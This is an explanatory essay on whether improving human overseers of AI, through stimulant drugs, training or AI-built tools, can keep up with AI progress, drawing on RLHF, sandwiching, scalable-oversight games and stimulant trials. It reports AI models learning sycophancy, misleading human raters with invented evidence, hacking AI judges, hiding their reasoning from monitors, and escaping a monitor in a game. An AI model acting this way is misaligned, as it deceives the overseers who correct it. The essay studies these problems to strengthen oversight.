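# Can Augmenting Human Overseers Keep Pace with the AI Systems They Supervise?

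## What human overseers do and how they might be improved

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people judging an AI system's outputs or actions in order to train the system, test it or decide whether to let it proceed. These people are called overseers, raters, judges or reviewers, depending on the job. Their job is getting harder because each generation of AI systems produces more work, and that work is longer and more difficult. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human at the end of the chain as fast becoming the weak link.

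One response is to improve the overseer. Some proposals would change the person through stimulant drugs, brain implants or genetic selection. Others would give the person a tool, such as an AI model that points out bugs in code. The AI systems keep improving too, which is a difficulty for all of these proposals.

### Where human judgement enters

A chatbot starts as a neural network that has learned to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it further on good answers written by people, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the steps. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer by how much a person would like it. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers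 that score higher. Nobody can write a formula that defines a good answer to every question, but people can often recognise a good answer. Rating answers is also quicker and cheaper than writing them, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

Developers also use human judgement in filters that block harmful text, benchmarks for grading models, and red-teaming, where people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. They often don't know how reliable that judgement is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which didn't report how often their raters agreed with each other.

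The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example from code review, in which a judge cannot tell whether a program will run just by reading it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, also require a decision about where in the process a person should oversee them. A person can set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a payment, watch the agent work or inspect the result, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that they see different things from each position. Someone who approves a plan to tidy up a database cannot see that, twenty steps later, the agent will pass the wrong table name to a delete command. Someone who approves every command is shown that error, but among hundreds of other commands, and may well approve it anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every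 action in a long chain as impossible. It recommends approval checkpoints matched to the risk and reversibility of an action, alongside monitoring and batch review, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

### How a rater's mistake becomes a trained behaviour

Suppose users often ask a chatbot to confirm something false, and the chatbot can either agree or politely correct them. Raters compare the two replies and pick the agreeing one 60% of the time because agreement is pleasant to read.

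Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 60% preference for the agreeing reply gives a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That is a mild bias, and a chatbot that merely copied the raters would agree with false claims 60% of the time. But training pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores higher, restrained mainly by a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the usual penalty, at strength β, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.41/β), or about 58 when β = 0.1. A chatbot that agreed with false claims one time in five before training would then agree about 94% of the time.

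Random carelessness would have done much less damage, because raters who flipped a coin would have produced a gap of zero and the chatbot would have learned nothing in either direction.

The numbers above are invented, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of the result. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes, true or not. To a first approximation, if agreeing answers score higher on average than the others, optimising the score produces more agreement. In the paper's computational experiments, such score gaps were common, and they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration considered.

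Real raters seem to have this bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. These ratings came from ordinary users rather than hired raters, but their preferences shaped the model's behaviour in the same way.

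Reward models tend to favour longer answers, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* offers two explanations: raters may reward informative answers, which happen to be longer, or they may like length itself, especially when they are tired and can't properly check the content. A developer would have trouble telling which explanation is right from the ratings alone.

### Scalable oversight, and why people stay in it

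*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean able to handle a large number of items. Amplified oversight aims for a human verdict as good as the one that person would reach if they understood every reason behind the AI's output and had unlimited time to reflect.

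The standard hope is to turn a hard judgement into an easier one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a hypothetical AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. No lawyer could check one in a reasonable time, but a lawyer could quickly judge a few suspicious lines that a second AI pointed out.

One alternative is to let an AI do all the judging. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces or supplements human raters with a model that follows rules written by people, and it scales to more data and harder tasks. The AI may also be more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared the two at checking facts in AI-written sentences. Their AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a trade-off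 in which human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

The best evidence for keeping humans is that they share fewer blind spots with AI models than the models share with each other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that AI feedback works even when the judging model and the model in training descend from the same starting point, but the two could then easily make the same mistakes. On safety-related tasks, Shi and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.60 between two AI models from different companies, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between humans and a model. Picking the right answer whenever either source had it would give 74.9% accuracy for the two AIs, and 78.1% to 79.1% for a human paired with one of them. Pairing with a human gives this advantage of three or four points even though the people were slightly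 less accurate than the models overall.

Jain and colleagues add that a capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience guarding against dishonest people.

They also argue that people are by definition the authority on what people want, and that those wants change. A good reply is that an AI could learn to predict the verdict of a panel of people reviewing a proposal, and would not need to convene the panel if its predictions were accurate. But people would still have to convene the panel occasionally to check that accuracy.

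Accountability is partly a legal requirement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. This includes being able to stay alert to their own tendency to trust a system, and to override or stop it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), legislators have postponed the main set of these obligations from August 2026 to December 2027.

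The strongest argument against human overseers is that a legal duty to oversee does not make anyone good at it. Governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds little in them about whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. Approval from someone who could not evaluate the work may be worse than no approval, because it looks like a check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without any intent to deceive. Their concern is research involving what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

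This supports keeping people in decisions where they catch something the AI misses, but not in every decision. Researchers can measure whether people catch what the AI misses.

### Changing the person or supplying a tool

Augmentation here means anything that raises an overseer's performance. Some methods change the person, such as drugs, training, brain stimulation, implants and genetic selection. Others are tools, such as decision aids, AI-written critiques, search results, staged debates between AIs and machine-checked proofs. Tools can improve as the AI under review gets stronger, because developers can do things like rebuild a critic from a newer model. A drug that sharpens attention, by contrast, will have the same effect next year as it does now.

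They also address different weaknesses. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and checking that requires expertise the overseer lacks. A stimulant could plausibly help with attention, but it will not provide missing expertise, such as knowledge of contract law.

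A related technique, routing, chooses between the human's answer and the AI's for each item, usually based on how confident each one is. It does not improve either the human or the AI.

### Measuring an improvement

Measuring a gain requires an unassisted baseline, which is the score that the same kind of overseer gets on the same items without help. Psychologists and doctors often report the gain as a standardised effect size (written d, g or SMD), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores on a memory test have a standard deviation of 15 points and a drug raises the average by 3, then d = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 lifts an average person above about 58% of the untreated group, and a gain of 0.8 lifts them above about 79%.

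Effect sizes make it possible to compare a pill with a training course, but they don't reveal how many AI errors an overseer will catch. For that it helps to split the items by whether the AI was right. Take ten items, of which the AI gets seven right:

| | Right, of the 7 the AI gets right | Right, of the 3 the AI gets wrong | Total right, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Overseer, unassisted | 4 | 2 | 6 |
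| Overseer who sees the AI's answer | 6 | 1 | 7 |

With the assistance, the overseer's accuracy rose from 60% to 70%, but the correction rate, the share of the AI's errors on which the human is right, fell from two in three to one in three. The gain in accuracy came entirely from items the AI got right. Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong is called over-reliance. The usual test for it, shown in the table, is whether people do worse on the AI's errors with the assistant than without it.

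Nor is there any complementarity, which would require the human and AI together to beat the better of the two alone. The assisted overseer gets seven right, and so does the AI. The unassisted overseer was actually the more useful partner. A perfect router, choosing the right answer whenever either party had it, would score nine with the unassisted overseer and only eight with the assisted one. (If the overseer's verdict is the only one that counts, total accuracy is still the number to watch. The correction rate matters when the AI's own answer is available anyway, which it increasingly is.)

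Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real data. With an assistant that broke each task into parts and suggested answers, the accuracy of three-person human committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on items the AI got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that comparisons between their conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the change.

### Sandwiching

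Scalable oversight is hard to test because if the AI outperforms everyone, nobody can check the overseer's work. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, which uses tasks where the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians try to make a language model give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. If the experts keep finding that an oversight method worked, there is some reason to trust it later, when no expert is good enough to check.

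Bowman and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first simple version in 2022. Their participants chatted with a language model of 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current systems, while answering multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept people from reading a story in full. Existing answer keys stood in for the experts. These were the results, in per cent correct:

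| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unassisted | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

This is complementarity as defined above, by a wide margin of about ten points. Participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to reset the conversation and repeat the question to see whether the model contradicted itself. They also became overconfident. When the group's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

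The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people per task. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system could. The experiment excluded one person from each task for performing too well. Without the model, those two people scored 84% and 89%, higher than the average participant scored with it. Excluding them made sense in a study of non-experts, but their scores hint that choosing the right person can matter as much as supplying the tool.

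A later reanalysis makes the result look less promising for the long run. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the MMLU conversations and found that people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. If cross-examination explained the original result, one would expect the opposite. They suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

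Most of the advantage disappeared in their own experiment. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, along with a chatbot whose direct answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Participants also received the interrogation tips from the 2022 study. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the chatbot's direct answer every time.

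## How fast AI systems improve and what a gain in the overseer is worth

Recchia and colleagues gave their participants a chatbot that stayed the same throughout the experiment. Working overseers face a new model every few months, so an aid that helps today may make little difference next year. How long a gain lasts depends on its size relative to a year of AI progress. Researchers measure AI progress fairly well, but putting a human gain on the same scale requires some calculation and several generous assumptions.

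### Measured rates of progress

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. As the website Globaia explains, only the differences between scores are meaningful. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. The best models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year.

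Extending Epoch's line to mid-November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, the top of that range. Some of the excess over 168 may come from changes in the index, because Epoch refits all the scores as it adds models and benchmarks. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while the November *Brief* gave it 169. Lee also scored the model separately at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, so a single number can mislead anyone who oversees only one kind of work.

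METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human completion time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

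AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

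By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks, which could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

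The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

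All of this concerns tasks with clear criteria for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks METR tried that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. These results are somewhat encouraging for human oversight, which relies on people's judgement.

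The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows.

Progress may be speeding up as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

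### Checking work that one could not have produced

A person does not have to match an AI system to oversee it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Working out by hand which two prime numbers multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check the answer is quick. A shopkeeper who can't write code can still tell that a new payment system charges customers twice.

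The difficulty of oversight depends on what the overseer has to confirm. If someone points to the line where a program deletes the wrong table, a competent programmer can confirm the fault in a minute. But approval usually requires confirming that there is no such fault, which for a 10,000-line program means reading every line and understanding the program about as well as its author did.

Longer tasks are a problem even if checking work remains much faster than doing it. Suppose a reviewer can check work in a twentieth of the time an expert would need to produce it. A 40-hour task then takes two hours to check. If AI systems take on tasks ten times longer each year, the reviewer needs 20 hours per task next year and 200 the year after. The rising number of outputs adds to the reviewer's workload.

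Some work also can't be checked quickly. A research direction can look promising for years before it fails. Developers have made fast progress in mathematics and coding because a computer can check many of the answers, which gives reinforcement learning a clear training signal. Human judgement is less necessary on those tasks than on the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

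How far behind can an overseer fall and still be useful? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who does the overseeing, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Both players have ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

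p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 36% when it is 100 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, and general ability translates into such skill only over a certain range. A slightly brighter toddler still loses every game of chess. At the other extreme, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and extra intelligence won't help either of them. Engels and colleagues therefore join three straight lines, where g is general ability, g₁ and g₂ are the two thresholds, and α is the slope between them:

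- skill = E₁, if g is at or below g₁
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = E₂, if g is at or above g₂

The slope can differ between the Guard and the Houdini in the same game. If a point of general ability adds more to the Guard's skill, oversight gets easier as both improve.

The researchers played AI models against each other in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two AIs that defend opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program that another model inspects. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

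In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guards' skill rose faster with general ability than the Houdinis' did. In Backdoor Code, the Guards had an advantage at low levels of ability, but the Houdinis' skill rose faster as ability increased.

Nested oversight splits a wide gap in ability into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players have the same general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability, the Guard has a 50% chance in a single step. Two steps of 200 points give 76% each, or 58% overall. Four steps of 100 points give 85% each, but only 52% overall. If the game favours neither side, splitting the gap in two lowers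 the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each of their games. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overall success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

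The overseers in these games were all AI models, and human judges of AI debates may do better or worse. The researchers told the models to deceive, whereas a real threat might come from a model that became deceptive through training. They also extrapolated the multi-step results from single-step games, assuming that the steps were independent. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The slopes are more useful because they give a reason to favor forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than it helps the system under review.

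### Turning a human gain into months

The Elo formula also allows a rough comparison between a human improvement and a year of AI progress.

Suppose a pill raises people's test scores by an effect size of 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who took the pill has a 55.6% chance of outscoring a random person who didn't. The Elo gap that gives a 55.6% chance of winning is 400 × log₁₀(0.556/0.444), or about 39 points.

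We can convert a gain in accuracy into Elo points using the odds of being right. If a judge improves from 50% to 60% accuracy on a set of items, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which is a gain of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points.

If AI systems gain 100 points a year in whatever skill it takes to get past an overseer, the gain from the pill lasts about five months before the overseer's chances are back where they started, and the gain in accuracy lasts about eight. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and 100 is just a round number. The next table shows how many months each gain, and a conventionally large effect size of 0.8, would last at other rates.

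| Gain in the overseer | Elo points | AI gains 50 a year | 100 a year | 200 a year | 300 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size 0.2 | 39 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy from 50% to 60% | 70 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Effect size 0.8 | 159 | 38.2 | 19.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |

If 100 points was the right figure for the years before October 2025, METR's central estimate of the acceleration implies that the 200 column applies for now. A small effect would then offset ten weeks of AI progress.

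The time it takes to develop and deploy an improvement also matters. If the pill takes five months to approve and distribute, the first people to take it will be about as far behind the AI as they were when the process began. If a method took five years to arrive, AI systems would by then be 500 points stronger than today's.

### One-off gains and growing gains

Giving the overseer a pill or a training course, or choosing a more capable overseer, produces a one-off gain. This delays when the AI catches up, but the overseer then loses ground as quickly as before. A tool that developers keep rebuilding from newer models can produce a growing gain, so the overseer loses ground more slowly.

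Here is what that means for an overseer who starts 100 points ahead of AI systems that gain 100 points a year. The percentages are the overseer's chances of winning:

| Aid | At the start | After one year | After three years | Years until the AI draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 50% | 24% | 1.0 |
| One-off gain of 39 points | 69% | 56% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Gain growing by 50 points a year | 64% | 57% | 43% | 2.0 |
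| Gain growing by 80 points a year | 64% | 61% | 56% | 5.0 |

The one-off gain looks best at the start, and after a year it is still almost level with the gain that grows by 50 points. An experiment on one day with one model would wrongly favour the one-off gain. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with newer models, rebuilding the aid each time.

Even the gain of 80 points a year only delays the point at which the AI overtakes the overseer. For the overseer to hold its position indefinitely, the aid has to add as many points each year as the AI gains.

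A critic that nobody updates provides a one-off gain, like the pill, rather than a growing one. A critic built from the newest model may share blind spots with the system it is checking. The overseer also still has to understand what the tool produces. A person who simply approves whatever the critic recommends will become more accurate as the critic improves, but all of that improvement comes from the critic.

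One-off gains can still be useful. A laboratory that expects a much better automated checker next year, for example, has good reason to keep its human reviewers effective until then.

### Weaknesses of the conversion

The effect size of 0.2 compares people with other people on some test, perhaps of memory. Treating it as 39 points of oversight skill assumes that the whole benefit carries over from remembering word lists to tasks such as finding a flaw in a proof. A person who doesn't know the relevant mathematics may be on the flat part of the curve that Engels and colleagues describe, where more general ability adds no oversight skill.

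The assumed rate of AI progress is just as uncertain. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon measures skill at getting past an overseer, and there is no established way to convert either into Elo points. That skill could also grow at a different rate from general ability. In Debate and Wargames, the Houdinis' ratings hardly changed with general ability, so a small fixed gain for the overseer might last for years on tasks like those, but it would disappear sooner on tasks like Backdoor Code.

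The same gain in accuracy can be worth different numbers of Elo points, depending on the starting accuracy. An increase from 50% to 60% is worth 70 points, while one from 80% to 90% is worth 141, though both mean ten more correct verdicts in every hundred.

A more serious problem is that the answer depends on which items one counts. In the ten-item example, seeing the AI's answers raised the invented overseer's accuracy on all the items from 60% to 70%, a gain of about 77 points. On the items the AI got wrong, it lowered accuracy from two in three to one in three, a loss of about 241 points. So a conversion based on overall accuracy can make an aid appear to add months of extra time when it has made the overseer worse at catching errors.

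The conversion also doesn't account for how training can make the AI's outputs harder to judge without making the AI more capable.

### When training rewards the errors that judges miss

Suppose a model gives 30 wrong answers in every 100, and its raters notice 20 of them. Training on the raters' verdicts penalises those 20 and rewards the other 10 as if they were correct. If training removes every kind of error that the raters notice and leaves the rest alone, the model then gives only 10 wrong answers in every 100, but the raters notice none of them. Their correction rate has fallen from two in three to zero, although they are as attentive as before. If training also makes the missed errors more common, as it did for the invented chatbot that learned to agree with false claims, the model will give more than 10 wrong answers.

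Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Participants had three to ten minutes to judge each output, either an answer to a reading question from QuALITY or a computer program. After standard RLHF training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved more of their outputs. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but the trained models backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the participants' tests. Those models are now far out of date, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones, but the incentive that produced the effects remains wherever a person's approval is the reward.

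A more recent experiment, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), tested whether how long a judge resists hacking depends mainly on its own skill or on how far ahead of the model it is. Wang trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with rewards from a fixed AI judge that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The results below are for the larger of the two models after 150 steps of training. Skill here means the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

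| Judge | Judge's skill | Solutions accepted, before and after | Solutions correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% | 78%, 99% | 61%, 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 70% | 65%, 93% | 61%, 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 69%, 90% | 61%, 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 87% | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |

After training, every judge accepted more solutions, but none of the models solved more problems. Under the two weakest judges, the model's accuracy fell by more than a quarter while its approval rate rose above 90%. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers, its accuracy rose by about five points. Even the strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly gave the number of pictures three people had drawn as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

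Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, training fooled the more skilled judges less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap between judge and model was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. In one comparison of two pairings, which Wang chose in advance, the judge that was further ahead of its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the gap explanation.

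This is limited evidence. Wang notes that 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. None of the judges were human, and in all but one pairing the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle.

If the result does carry over to people, it strengthens the case for improving human raters' skills. A more skilled rater would miss fewer errors, so training would reward fewer of them, even as the AI improves faster than the rater. The improvement would need to come before or during training, because a rater who improves afterwards starts with a model already shaped by the errors earlier raters missed.

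## Stimulant drugs, cognitive training and the selection of abler people

A pill is the quickest way to try to improve an overseer's thinking, because it takes effect within a couple of hours. Healthy people who want to think better mostly take the prescription stimulants modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and d-amphetamine. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, and the other two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

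### Stimulants in rested people

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose of one of these drugs with a placebo. The participants were healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Each drug had its own meta-analysis, with these standardised effect sizes:

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect (95% interval) | Abilities that improved |
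|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; inhibitory control, 0.27 |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

Updating means replacing old items in working memory with new ones, and inhibitory control means holding back an automatic response. The estimate for d-amphetamine is as large as the one for methylphenidate, but results varied so much between studies that the true average could easily be zero.

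Under the generous conversion used earlier, methylphenidate's effect of 0.21 would offset about five months of AI progress at 100 Elo points a year, and modafinil's effect of 0.12 would offset less than three months.

The real effects may be smaller, because Roberts and colleagues could not get usable data from 22 other papers, many of which had found no effect. Raising the dose may not help. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 trials and found an effect of 0.10, with no significant difference between doses of 100 and 200 milligrams. For methylphenidate and amphetamine, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) reports a medium-sized benefit for remembering things after a delay. But it also reports signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published,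 and concludes that the overall benefit is probably modest.

*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) tested methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine in 48 men, each of whom took one of the drugs on one day and a placebo on another. A day after studying 72 words, men in the methylphenidate group remembered about 21 of them with the drug and 14 with the placebo. Better recall is not much use to a rater who has the document open, however. Caffeine shortened reaction times, and modafinil had no significant effect on any test. None of the drugs significantly improved logical reasoning, which a reviewer probably needs more than memory for word lists, but with only 16 men per drug, the trial could have missed a small improvement.

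### Stimulants on harder tasks

In a typical reaction-time test, a person presses a button when a signal appears. This requires no planning, and closer attention nearly always helps. Someone reviewing a program, however, has to decide where to look first, keep track of what they have ruled out, and judge when to stop.

The knapsack problem has more in common with reviewing. A person sees items with different weights and values and has to choose the most valuable set within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are one 6 kg item worth $9 and two 5 kg items worth $7 each. The obvious approach is to start with the item worth most per kilogram, which is the 6 kg one, but then nothing else fits and the bag is worth $9. The two 5 kg items together are worth $14. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible combinations. Checking that a bag is under the limit is easy, but being sure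 that no better bag exists takes a systematic search, much as approving a program requires confidence that no serious fault remains.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave this task to 40 people aged 18 to 35. (This is Elizabeth Bowman, not the Bowman of the sandwiching experiment.) Each person came in four times, at least a week apart, and took a different capsule each time: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The order varied, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. The doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe, to match how people usually use the drugs without a prescription. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, participants worked on eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items each. They attempted every problem twice, with up to four minutes per attempt, and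 nobody told them whether their answers were right.

The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt, and on d-amphetamine about 19 seconds longer. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems with methylphenidate as on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also moved items in and out of the bag six or seven more times. Modafinil had smaller effects on time and moves, which could have been due to chance.

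Despite the extra work, the drugs made no significant difference to how often participants found the best answer, which was about half the time. The average value of their bags fell slightly on the drugs. Each move added less value than on placebo, and the first full bag people put together had less in common with the best one. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people's choices more random.

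The best performers seem to have lost the most. People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's value per move on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for d-amphetamine. If something similar happens in reviewing, stimulants would be a poor choice for a laboratory's strongest reviewers.

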